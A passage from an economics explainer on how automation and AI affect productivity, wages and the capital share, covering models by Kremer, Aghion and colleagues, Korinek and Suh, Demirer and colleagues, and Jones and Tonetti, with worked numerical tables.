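A rise in productivity growth would be more persuasive if it lasted several years. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford lab, put US productivity growth in 2025 at roughly 2.7%, almost double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. But by July, the lab's tracker still showed no break from recent levels of labor productivity growth. Even a lasting increase would be compatible with σ below 1, since automation can raise growth for decades before the remaining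 tasks hold it back.

### From modest price changes to nearly free tasks

The formula for free tasks assumes that σ stays constant as the price of those tasks falls to zero. Most of the estimates come from much smaller changes. In Young's data, wages rose by about 36% relative to the rental price of capital over 34 years. Oberfield and Raval compare wages across American cities and towns at a single point in time. Neither design can show how firms would produce if half of their inputs cost almost nothing.

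A constant σ is a convenient assumption, but σ can also be allowed to vary. Growiec and Mućk (2015) construct production functions in which the elasticity between capital and labor changes with income shares or with capital per worker, and estimate them on postwar US data. Two such functions can be almost identical over the range of past data but give very different results when tasks are nearly free.

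An essential minimum would make σ fall. In the two-task example with σ at ½, where output stops at 2, each unit of output needs at least half a unit of task 2. Suppose the real minimum is 0.8 units, perhaps because a kindergarten class needs an adult in the room no matter how good its software is. Output then stops at 1.25 instead of 2. Starting from equal amounts of both tasks, firms would reach this limit only after the price of task 1 had fallen by 64% relative to the price of task 2. With a 36% change in relative prices, like the one in Young's data, the measured elasticity would still be ½.

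Redesigning production could instead make σ rise. When factory-made parts become cheaper, builders of conventional houses can do little to reduce site work. Over time, though, they can switch to prefabricated houses, which need more factory work and less site work. Economists who study only the conventional method would miss this switch and find a low elasticity. An economy can also be far more flexible than any of its firms. As Oberfield and Raval recall, Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms with completely fixed input requirements can add up to a Cobb-Douglas economy if those requirements differ across firms in the right way.

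Inventors may also respond to prices. In *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, Acemoglu (2025) points out that the standard result, in which more capital raises wages, depends critically on technology not changing in response to the capital. Oberfield and Raval's estimates hold the nationally available technology fixed. When they extend their model to let innovation respond to wages, they find that a capital–labor elasticity that starts below 1 rises in the long run but stays below 1. Part of this increase may come from automation, which task models already count separately, so raising σ by the full amount could count that automation twice.

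If redesign did bring σ close to 1, output would still have a cap, but the cap might not matter for a long time. At σ = 0.9, if cognitive work made up one third of costs and became free, output would eventually grow 38-fold, even if none of the displaced workers found other work.

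## Firms in which each task affects the value of the others

Tasks in a firm can depend on each other through quality as well as quantity, because one mistake can spoil everyone else's work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) builds a production function around such mistakes. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because cold weather made one type, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction.

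### Kremer's production function

In Kremer's model, a firm needs n tasks to make its product, and one worker does each task. The worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a small flaw that always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

Y = K^α · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) · n · B

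where K is the firm's capital and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Quantity cannot replace quality in this formula. A restaurant with a mediocre chef does not solve the problem by hiring a second mediocre chef.

For a given amount of capital, the product of the qualities is the share of potential output that the firm achieves. A firm with ten tasks, each at a quality of 0.9, achieves 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of its potential output. Perfecting one task raises this share to 0.39, a gain of 0.04. Perfecting nine raises it to 0.9, and perfecting the tenth then adds 0.1. The same improvement in one task is therefore worth more than twice as much when the other nine are perfect as when they are at 0.9.

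Firms with good workers gain the most from hiring more good workers, so they outbid other firms for those workers. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, and why small differences in skill can produce large differences in income between countries. With ten tasks, a capital share of one third and a fixed rental price of capital, workers who are all 1% better earn about 16% more.

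The order of tasks matters if workers can detect a mistake and stop. The best workers then take the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. In Kremer's example, assistants in Rembrandt's studio prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt added the face and hands.

### Two kinds of limit with one name

In Kremer's formula, output has a limit because quality cannot exceed 1. If nine of a firm's tasks are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.9, the firm produces 0.9 of its potential output until the tenth improves. In the CES models, no task has a ceiling, and output is limited because σ is below 1.

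The two formulas also differ well before output reaches its limit. In Kremer's, raising the quality of any task by 10%, say from 0.5 to 0.55, raises output by 10%, however badly the other tasks are done. In the earlier two-task example with σ at ½, 10% more of task 1 raises output by almost 5% at first, but by only 0.09% once machines have multiplied its quantity by 100. If quality had no ceiling, improving one task without limit would raise output in Kremer's formula without limit, as in the Cobb-Douglas case. Because firms can copy the whole production process as often as they like, the ceiling limits each copy's output, not the size of the economy.

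Economists and commentators often use "weak links" for both Kremer's theory and the CES case with σ below 1. The blog Conversable Economist, summarizing Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, introduces Kremer's theory as "also known as a theory of weak links" and then turns to the calculation for free software, which comes from a CES function. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor 2026) uses the term for the CES case. Evidence for one kind of limit is not evidence for the other. For example, a factory where any defect ruins the product may still be able to replace labor with machines easily.

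### Automation that frees time for the remaining tasks

In a 2015 article quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor applied Kremer's reasoning to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a second effect in *O-Ring Automation*. Because a worker's time is limited, a worker who no longer has to do some tasks can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

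The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model step by step. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the qualities, so the worker does best by dividing the time equally:

output before automation = (a·h/n)ⁿ

The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ. If it automates k tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the other n − k:

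output after automation = θ^k · (a·h/(n−k))^(n−k)

The table applies these formulas to a worker with eight hours and four tasks. Output before automation is 1. The last three columns differ in the machine's quality relative to the worker's original quality.

| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Half as good | Equally good | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.19 | 2.37 | 4.74 |
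| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | none | 0.06 | 1 | 16 |

Automating one task raises output by 19% even if the machine does it only half as well as the worker did, because the worker then spends a third more time on each of the other three tasks.

The table also shows why a firm may automate several tasks at once. Suppose the machine is as good as the worker was, and renting it for one task costs 1.45 times the value of the original output. Automating one task adds 1.37 to output, which does not cover the rent. Automating two adds 3 and costs 2.90, so it is profitable. As the rent gradually falls below 1.5, the firm goes straight from no automated tasks to two.

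The last task is different because the worker now spends all eight hours on it and does it four times as well as before. A machine with the worker's original quality would therefore cut output from 4 to 1. The firm would still automate the task if the wage saved exceeded the rent for a fourth machine by more than 3. aleximas emphasizes that once a firm automates the only remaining task, it no longer pays the worker at all, which gives it a strong reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, calls the effect on wages less predictable once full automation becomes credible, because the worker is worth more to the firm but the firm also has a better alternative.

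The gains in the table are so large because quality rises in proportion to time and has no ceiling. Under Kremer's ceiling, they would be much smaller. Suppose machines take over five of ten tasks at a quality of 0.9, and the worker uses the extra time to perfect the other five. Output rises by 69%, from 0.35 to 0.59 of its potential. Without the ceiling, the same change would multiply output by 32.

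There is some evidence that workers put the time freed by automation into their remaining tasks. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer to collect payment, and automating one of the two tasks led cashiers to put more effort into the other. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which higher average exposure to AI reduces demand for labor, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks can increase it because workers move to the rest of the job.

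Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, exposure indexes, which add up the risk of automation task by task, overstate how many workers machines will displace. This may not hold if demand for the product barely grows. In an example from aleximas, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm needs only one worker.

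### Chains of tasks with a single check

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of tasks, which they call steps. A worker can do a task by hand, or let AI attempt it and check the result. If one attempt takes t minutes of prompting and checking and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q, because the worker tries again until it succeeds. The worker can also give AI several consecutive tasks and check only the final result. The expected time for this chain is

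(t for the last task) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

As in Kremer's formula, the probabilities multiply, so a longer chain fails more often. But it still needs only one check per attempt.

Here is one of their examples, with the times read as minutes.

| Task | By hand | One AI attempt | AI success rate | AI with its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
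| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each task is done by whichever method is faster for that task alone, a person does the first two and AI does the third, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. AI therefore does task 2, although it usually fails at it and a person is faster, because doing task 2 by hand would break the chain and require handling task 1 separately.

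This result assumes that checking the final output takes four minutes whether AI did one task or all three. If the check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would no longer save time. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may need longer checks, but argue that chaining still saves time as long as the additional checking takes less time than doing the added task on its own.

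The order of tasks can determine whether the firm uses AI at all. Suppose two tasks each take 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes per AI attempt, with a 70% success rate, and two others each take 6 minutes by hand or 3.5 minutes per AI attempt, with a 30% success rate. If the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest and takes 28 minutes. If the two tasks with the 70% success rate are consecutive, an AI chain does both in 12.2 minutes instead of the 16 they take by hand, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

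Chaining also makes the gains from better AI uneven. In another of the paper's examples, a two-task job takes 14 minutes by hand. AI succeeds at the easy task with probability α, which measures its quality, and at the hard task with probability α¹¹. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.92 only reduces the time to 10.3 minutes, because AI helps with just the easy task. Above roughly 0.92, AI does both tasks in a chain, and the time falls to 4 minutes as α reaches 1.

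Over longer periods, firms can also change which tasks belong to which job. In the model, a job's wage depends on all the skills it requires, so a firm saves on wages by splitting the job into narrower ones. But each split adds a hand-off, in which one worker has to explain the work to the next. A professor, for example, wipes the board despite earning more than the task alone would pay, because finding someone else in the middle of a lecture would cost more. The cost of a hand-off depends on where it occurs, and is lower after a design is finished than in the middle of an analysis.

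AI can make jobs broader by reducing the skill a worker needs, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it can also make jobs narrower by making hand-offs easier, for example by summarizing what the first worker did. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also finds that AI can change how firms divide tasks among jobs without automating any task, by reducing how much context people lose when work changes hands.

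### Evidence from AI use

Demirer and colleagues test the model with two sets of tasks. The first is O\*NET, a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. It does not record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to order the tasks in each occupation. The second is a catalog of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners documented the order of tasks. The data on which tasks AI does come from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, not from firms' records.

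In both sets, AI-executed tasks appear next to each other more often than expected by chance, but the chains are short, averaging 1.45 tasks in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. In O\*NET, AI is 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also does the one immediately before or after. Comparing similar tasks or occupations reduces this to about 4 to 6 points, against an overall rate of 13%. In those comparisons, whether AI does a task two positions away makes no detectable difference.

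The third test is whether people use AI less when the tasks suited to it are scattered. They do in the documented business processes, but the O\*NET data show no clear effect. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the better record of task order in the business processes. However, the data on AI use are weaker for the business processes, because they come from matching each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar description. Neighboring steps with similar wording could get the same label and look like a chain. The O\*NET results have a related problem if the language model tended to put similar tasks together, although they hold up under ten other prompts. Demirer and colleagues present all three results as associations, not causal effects.

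### From firms to economy-wide models

If chaining is common, most economy-wide models forecast the automated share, β, poorly because they compare costs one task at a time. Their forecast is too low where a chain would include neighboring tasks that people do better. It can be too high where a task is worth automating only as part of a chain, and the neighboring tasks prevent that chain from forming.

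β can rise smoothly across the whole economy even when individual firms change suddenly, because firms have different workflows and costs and so reorganize at different times. A large improvement in AI that reaches every firm at once could still push many of them over the threshold together.

Demirer and colleagues also show that their firms can add up to a CES economy with σ below 1. Their argument is like Houthakker's, with firms that differ in how well they use AI. When the labor that checks AI's work becomes cheaper, AI becomes worthwhile for more firms, and the economy's mix of inputs changes. This supports using a CES function but gives no reason to choose a σ of 0.3 over one of 0.5, because the derivation works for any value below 1. The elasticity also measures substitution between capital and two kinds of labor, not between individual tasks. The function's weights depend on how firms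 organize work, so a simulation that keeps them fixed while AI improves leaves out the reorganization.

The economy-wide cap also depends on how much of the freed labor moves to the remaining tasks. Workers can move more easily when those tasks belong to the job they already have. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents already knows how to advise clients and can do more of it the same day, while a truck driver whose whole job is automated has to find a different job.

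## How the pace of automation sets the growth rate

Making a fixed group of tasks free raises output only once. But machines have kept taking over new tasks for more than two centuries. Aghion and colleagues show, in a model circulated in 2017 and published in 2019, that this process can keep an economy growing indefinitely, even though tasks are complements and people always have some left to do. The growth rate then depends on σ and the automation rate x, the fraction of the remaining labor tasks that machines take over each year.

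### Capital spread over more tasks, labor over fewer

All tasks in the model are equally important, and a unit of capital or a unit of labor produces one unit of a task. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. Firms spread their capital evenly over the automated tasks and their labor evenly over the others, so each automated task has K/β units of capital and each remaining task has L/(1 − β) units of labor. With these amounts, the CES production function becomes

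Y = A · [β · (K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β) · (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 and A = 1, this simplifies to

1/Y = β²/K + (1 − β)²/L

The table applies the simpler formula to an economy with 3 units of capital and 1 unit of labor.

| Automated share (β) | Capital per automated task | Labor per remaining task | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 4% | 1.65 |
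| 50% | 6 | 2 | 3.00 | 25% | 2.25 |
| 60% | 5 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 43% | 2.04 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 75% | 1.00 |

Output rises because firms can use plentiful capital for work that scarce labor did before. It stops rising once 75% of tasks are automated, because each automated task then has as much capital as each remaining task has labor. If machines could do more tasks than that, firms would have too little capital to benefit, and people would do some of the tasks that machines can do. Output would stay at 4, the sum of capital and labor.

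Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that if the amount of capital is fixed, automation first raises the wage and then lowers it for any σ below 1. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers them. The second effect eventually outweighs the first unless the economy adds capital.

Collecting the β terms gives a shorter version of the production function, which Aghion and colleagues write as

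Y = A · F(B·K, C·L), where B = (1/β)^(1/(1−σ)) and C = (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

F is a CES function of two inputs, and B and C measure how productive capital and labor are. When β rises, C rises and B falls. Automation therefore has the same effect on output as a technology that makes workers more productive and machines less productive. At σ = 0.5, raising β from 50% to 75% increases C from 4 to 16 and reduces B from 4 to 1.8.

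Automation lowers B, even though it improves what machines can do, because it spreads a given amount of capital over more tasks, and this has the larger effect on B when tasks are complements. It raises C because it concentrates labor in fewer tasks. Going from 50% to 75% automation halves the number of tasks that need people and doubles the labor in each, so the labor term in the sum falls to a quarter of its old value. In the earlier example of a journey by plane and car, the drive would become half as long and the car twice as fast. If σ were above 1, automation would instead raise B and lower C.

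The result helps with an old puzzle in growth theory. In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa proved that balanced growth generally requires technology that acts as if it made workers more productive. Philip Trammell, who reviewed the paper by Aghion and colleagues in 2023, calls the literal reading "absurd" because it describes people working ever faster beside machines that never change. In the model, technical progress can consist entirely of machines taking over more tasks, and workers become more productive because they concentrate on the remaining tasks.

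### The race that determines the capital share

The ratio of the capital share to the labor share is

capital share / labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) × (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

A higher β raises the ratio because capital earns income from more tasks. More capital per worker makes automated tasks relatively cheap, which lowers the ratio through the Baumol effect. Aghion and colleagues suggest that this effect may be why agriculture and manufacturing have shrunk as a share of GDP while machines have taken over more of the work in them.

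At σ = 0.5, raising β from one half to two thirds quadruples the ratio. Capital per worker would also have to quadruple, from 3 units to 12 in the example, to bring the capital share back to 25%. Whether capital accumulates that quickly depends on how fast automation proceeds and how much people save. Aghion and colleagues did not model the decision to automate because they judged that economists know too little about it. Instead, they compared several possible paths for β.

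### A one-time gain or continuing growth

Suppose first that automation stops before β reaches 1 and that no other technology improves. If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital grows until it equals four years of output, at which point saving only replaces what wears out. At σ = 0.5, output per worker settles at 3.75 if β stops at 50%, and at 13.75 if it stops at 75%. Raising β from 50% to 75% automates half of the remaining tasks and multiplies output by 3.7, but growth then returns to zero. If the general technology level, A, also improves, growth returns to the rate of that improvement.

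Now suppose that automation continues, and that machines take over the same fraction x of the remaining tasks every year. β approaches 1 but never reaches it. B also approaches 1, so the thinning of capital eventually stops mattering, while C keeps growing at x/(1 − σ) a year. Saving lets capital grow at the same rate, which gives

long-run growth = x/(1 − σ)

With σ at 0.5 and x at 1%, the formula gives growth of 2% a year. The number of tasks that need people halves about every 70 years, and each halving quadruples C, which works out to about 2% a year.

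Capital's share of income also settles down. In the long run it is

capital share = ((growth + depreciation) / (saving rate × A))^((1−σ)/σ)

With a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and A constant at 1, capital's share of income is 0.07/0.20, or 35%. People therefore keep 65% of income, although they do an ever smaller fraction of the tasks. If the economy starts with no automation, after about 460 years people do only 1% of tasks and still earn almost two thirds of income from them.

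Growth nears its long-run rate well before the capital share nears its long-run level. In this example, when machines do half of all tasks, growth is already about 1.8% but the capital share is only 9%. The capital share reaches 28% when machines do 90% of tasks. In the first simulation in the paper by Aghion and colleagues, the capital share also rises slowly, from zero to about one third. Trammell's review describes this slow rise as a strength, because the capital share has risen over the long run.

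But the same numbers fit today's economy poorly because they imply a capital share near 35% only after machines have taken over almost all tasks. Korinek and Suh avoid this problem by lowering A to 0.5 and setting the depreciation rate at 10%. Their simulated economy starts with a labor share of 66% when machines do 61% of tasks. With σ at 0.5 and x at 1%, it also grows by about 2% a year, and its labor share falls slightly.

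### Why x might be constant

In the model, x is an assumption. Korinek and Suh offer one reason why it might be constant. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially at a constant rate. If task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very complex tasks, each doubling of that maximum automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks.

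Suppose the limit doubles every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, and x is 1%. Each doubling then removes about 2% of the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh note that the computation used to train leading AI systems has doubled roughly every six months. If the limit rose at that pace, x would be 4% and long-run growth would be 8%. These results depend on the tail of the distribution of task complexity. If the tasks people do have a maximum complexity, machines will eventually reach it, and β will then equal 1.

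Measurements of x are very rough so far. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used ChatGPT Deep Research to estimate that x has historically been around 2% a year, and they plan to improve the estimate. In the formula, an x of 2% gives growth of 2.9% at σ = 0.3 and 4% at σ = 0.5, both higher than the US trend. This comparison is an imperfect test of the formula because Jones and Tonetti measure x for a model in which tasks differ in cost and machines improve at different rates.

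### When automation outpaces capital

Under the formula x/(1 − σ), faster automation brings faster growth. The exception is when x is so high relative to the saving rate that the capital share approaches 1 and capital alone drives growth. Aghion and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote and credit it to Pascual Restrepo.

The reason is that capital has a maximum growth rate. If machines did every task in the example, one unit of capital would produce one unit of output a year. People would save 0.20 units of that output and 0.05 units of capital would wear out, so the capital stock would grow by 15%. It cannot grow faster with the same saving rate and technology. Capital can therefore keep up with the growing productivity of labor as long as x/(1 − σ) is below 15%, which means x must be below 7.5% when σ = 0.5.

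Korinek and Suh work out what happens on both sides of this threshold and find a second threshold for wages. The table shows their results applied to the example.

| Automation rate (x) | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Long-run capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 6% | 6% | 55% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| 7.5% | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 100% |
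| 15% or more | 15% | 0% | 100% |

When x is between 7.5% and 15%, capital is the scarce input. Further automation no longer speeds up growth, but it still moves workers into fewer tasks. Wages grow at (15% − x)/σ, slower than output, so the labor share shrinks toward zero even as workers get richer. Korinek and Suh's proposition gives a labor share of one in this range, but their wage formula implies zero.

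If x is above 15%, the amount of labor per remaining task grows faster than capital can. Eventually a remaining task has as much labor as an automated task has capital, as in the last row of the first table. Some workers then return to tasks that machines can do, and their wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. In the example, the wage then stays at 1 while output continues to grow by 15% a year.

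Wages therefore grow fastest at the first threshold, where x is 7.5%. Korinek and Suh find that if machines would otherwise soon do everything, slowing automation could bring workers significant gains, but the economy would forgo a growing fraction of output.

### How much the threshold depends on saving and technology

The 15% growth rate depends heavily on A, the amount a unit of capital would produce if machines did everything, and nobody has observed such an economy. Setting A at 1 is convenient, and at σ = 0.5 it happens to give a realistic long-run capital share. At σ = 0.3, an economy with 2% growth and the same saving and depreciation needs an A of about 0.55 for its capital share to settle at 35%. Capital alone would then produce growth of only 6% a year, and the threshold for x would fall to 4.2%.

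Growth depends just as much on saving. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, growth reaches 18% a year when machines do every task, because households eventually save 56% of output. If they saved 20%, saving would only replace worn-out capital, and growth would be zero.

Aghion and colleagues keep the saving rate fixed, which the economist Seth Benzell, another reviewer of their paper, considers its main weakness. In Benzell's research, young workers save for retirement out of their wages, while the old spend what they have. Automation shifts income from the young to the old, which can reduce investment enough to lower output for later generations. But Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than those who live mainly on income from capital, so automation could instead increase investment. Automation could therefore raise or lower the growth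 rate that capital can sustain.

A burst of automation can also push an economy over the threshold temporarily and hurt workers for years, even if the long-run pace of automation is well below the threshold. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines take over a large share of tasks within a few years and the rest only slowly. Wages collapse at first because there is too little capital for so many automated tasks. After about nine years, the economy has accumulated enough capital to make labor scarce again, and wages start to rise.

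### Constant shares and bursts of automation

In the model so far, automation is the only source of progress. Aghion and colleagues call this too extreme, since people also invent better machines for tasks that machines already do. In the example, if A rises by 1% a year and x is 1%, long-run growth is 3%. But capital becomes ever more abundant relative to labor, and the capital share eventually halves about every 70 years. Balanced growth would return if A improved only capital and rose exactly as fast as automation reduces B, but that would be a coincidence unless something in the economy linked the two rates.

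A second simulation in Aghion and colleagues' paper lets A rise by 2% a year and chooses the path of β that keeps the capital share constant. This requires

x = β × (1 − σ) × growth of capital per worker

With β at 50%, σ at 0.5 and capital per worker growing by 3% a year, x has to be 0.75%. If automation is faster than this, the capital share rises, and if it is slower, the share falls. Along this path, with a constant workforce, output grows at

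growth of output = growth of A + β × growth of capital

Output therefore grows faster as β rises, even though capital's share of income stays constant. If capital grew as fast as output, output would grow at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − β, or 2.5% when machines do 20% of tasks and 4% when they do half. Actual growth is somewhat lower, because capital grows more slowly than output when output accelerates.

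Automation stops after 150 years in this simulation. The capital share, which is smaller than β, then replaces β in the growth formula. If β is 60%, the capital share is one third and capital is growing by 4% a year, growth falls immediately from 4.4% to 3.3%, then gradually declines toward 2%, the growth rate of A. If A were constant, even the path with constant shares could not sustain growth, because output would always grow more slowly than capital and saving would not keep up with the capital stock.

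In the third simulation, 30-year periods of automation alternate with 30-year pauses, while A rises by 0.4% a year throughout. During a period of automation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and both growth and the capital share tend to rise. During a pause, growth slows, and the capital share gradually falls as capital becomes more abundant. In year 100, ten years into a pause, growth is low but the capital share is still high. Aghion and colleagues compare this with recent decades in the United States and call the resemblance superficial.

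That caution is justified because they also report that other parameter values can produce a wide range of outcomes, including a capital share that later rises instead of falling. In the review, Trammell calls the simulation "rather ad hoc" and finds it unsurprising that fluctuations in automation lead to fluctuations in growth. The simulation shows that a pause in automation could cause a slowdown in growth, but it gives no evidence that this happened in the US.

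### After machines take over every task

If machines do every task in producing goods, output is A × K, and workers no longer limit it. If A stays at 1, growth is 15%, the same rate as when automation outpaces capital. If A continues to rise, growth keeps accelerating, which is the Type I explosion described earlier.

Trammell's review adds that A only has to rise without limit for this to happen, and does not have to grow exponentially. If A increased by a fixed 0.01 each year, for example, A's growth rate would fall toward zero, but with a saving rate of 20%, each increase would add 0.2 percentage points to the growth rate of capital.

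The difference between almost complete and complete automation is therefore very large. With A rising by 1% a year and x at 1%, long-run growth never exceeds 3%, even after people's share of tasks has fallen below one in a thousand. Once that share is zero, growth has no upper limit. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to change direction at this point, because further automation brings no benefit. The valuable inventions are then those that let machines produce machines faster, which in this model means a higher A.

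Growth driven by capital alone also assumes that everything machines need can be produced. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which receives 10% of income, and keep A constant. Each additional machine then has less of the resource to work with, and people stop adding capital once its return no longer justifies more saving. Output stops growing, even if machines take over only a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In that simulation, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, labor is no longer scarcer than capital, although people still have tasks that no machine can do.

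## Better machines, wider automation and the record of US growth since 1950

In the model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, general technical progress makes capital ever more abundant, and the capital share shrinks unless automation happens to offset this exactly. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024) show how the two forces can balance while people still do much of the work. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since used a similar framework to estimate how much of US growth since 1950 came from automation.

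### Two ways for machines to advance

In Jones and Liu's framework, machines take over tasks from people and get better at the tasks they already do. Wider automation raises the capital share, while better machines lower it through the Baumol effect when tasks are complements.

The table uses an example economy in which machines do half of all tasks, σ is 0.5 and the capital share is 35%. The ratio of capital to output is the same in every row.

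| Change | Capital share | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 1 |
| Machines become twice as productive | 17.5% | 1.27 |
| Machines do 71% of tasks instead of 50% | 70% | 1.35 |
| Both | 35% | 2.91 |

Better machines or wider automation alone raises output per worker by about a third and changes the capital share substantially. Together they nearly triple output per worker and leave the capital share unchanged. Although all of the progress is in machines, the productivity of capital in the aggregate production function, B, is unchanged, and only the productivity of labor, C, rises. Jones and Liu's framework therefore satisfies Uzawa's theorem, which seemed to require technology that improves workers.

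Machine improvement and automation still have to keep pace with each other, and firms' choices partly link them. When tasks are complements, better machines make capital cheaper relative to labor, so firms gain from automating the next task. Jones and Liu also model the research behind both kinds of advance, so the pace of automation results from innovation instead of being assumed.

### New work for people

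In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) derive balanced growth from a different mechanism. In their model, inventors can automate existing tasks or create new ones at which people have an advantage. Automation reduces the cost of producing with labor, which makes further automation less attractive and new tasks more attractive. After a burst of automation, inventors therefore shift their efforts to new tasks until these again appear as fast as old ones are automated. However, if capital is cheap enough relative to labor in the long run, machines eventually perform every task.

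Their research brief, also called *The Race between man and machine* (2018), explains the mechanism through the labor share. Automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, so new tasks that use labor become more profitable. The brief calls this a powerful force toward balance but says it is not guaranteed to be powerful enough.

Both explanations predict a stable capital share, so a stable share cannot show which is right. They differ in the fraction of all tasks that people do. With new tasks, people can keep the same fraction indefinitely. In Jones and Liu's framework, the fraction shrinks, and people earn a stable share of income from a narrower range of work.

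### Automation that learns from production

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, connect better machines and wider automation through data. Whenever a person or a machine performs a task, the work leaves data that can help machines do it. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to

data^η, with η between 0 and 1

At η = 0.5, doubling a machine's productivity takes four times as much data. The same data can improve machines at tasks they already do and make them good enough to take over new ones.

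When tasks are complements, automation in this model never stops permanently. If it did, people would keep producing data at the remaining tasks, so machines' potential productivity there would rise without limit. Capital would also keep getting cheaper relative to labor. Machines would eventually become cheaper than workers for some of those tasks, and automation would resume.

The last stretch of automation is slow as long as the amount of capital is fixed, because the fraction of tasks that people do declines as a power law in time. If that fraction were proportional to 1/time, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, then take 20 years to halve again and another 40 to halve after that. The automation rate, x, would fall toward zero, whereas it is constant in Aghion and colleagues' formula for long-run growth.

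Wages first rise and then level off. Because tasks are complements, the economy needs a lot of the work that machines cannot yet do well, and doing that work creates the data for automating it, so that labor, as Farboodi and colleagues write, "trains its own replacement". If people can also accumulate capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date, while long-run wages still stagnate. A close connection between better machines and wider automation is therefore not enough for balanced growth.

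The model also allows data from one task to help with others. If chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, machines eventually take over almost everything whatever the value of σ. That can take a long time if data mostly circulates within a core of tasks that machines already do.

The explosive result depends on machine productivity having no upper limit. Farboodi and colleagues base this on research showing that language models' prediction errors fall steadily with more training data. They assume that productivity is the inverse of these errors, raised to some power, an assumption they call "substantial". In Kremer's production function, by contrast, cutting a task's error rate from 2% to 1% raises its quality only from 0.98 to 0.99. If most tasks are like that, more data will soon add little to output.

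### Why switching a task adds nothing to productivity

The effect of automation on past growth depends partly on what counts as automation. Jones and Tonetti show that switching a task from labor to capital normally contributes nothing by itself to TFP growth.

A task might cost $100 a day by hand and $110 by machine. The machine version becomes 5% cheaper each year, while wages stay the same. After about two years both methods cost $100, and the firm switches. The switch itself doesn't change the firm's costs, so TFP stays the same. Ten years after the switch, the machine does the task for $60, while a firm that kept using labor would still pay $100. All of the gain comes from improvements after the switch, but only firms that switched receive it.

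Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new firms such as Apple and Google. The share is very small if firms count as new only in their first year, and nearly 100% if every firm founded since 1900 counts.

Switching a task to a machine has zero effect on TFP only if costs change smoothly. If a new machine can do the $100 task for $40 from the start, the switch saves $60 at once and raises TFP. Gradual change is a reasonable approximation for tractors or machine tools over several decades, but it may fit less well for software that millions of firms can start using on the same day.

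For the economy as a whole, the accounting reduces to

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Human improvement and machine improvement measure how fast people and machines get better at the tasks they do. Baseline growth is human improvement plus general progress, such as better products, that does not depend on whether people or machines do the work. The capital share appears in the formula because machines' faster improvement applies only to the tasks that machines do.

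### How Jones and Tonetti measure machine improvement

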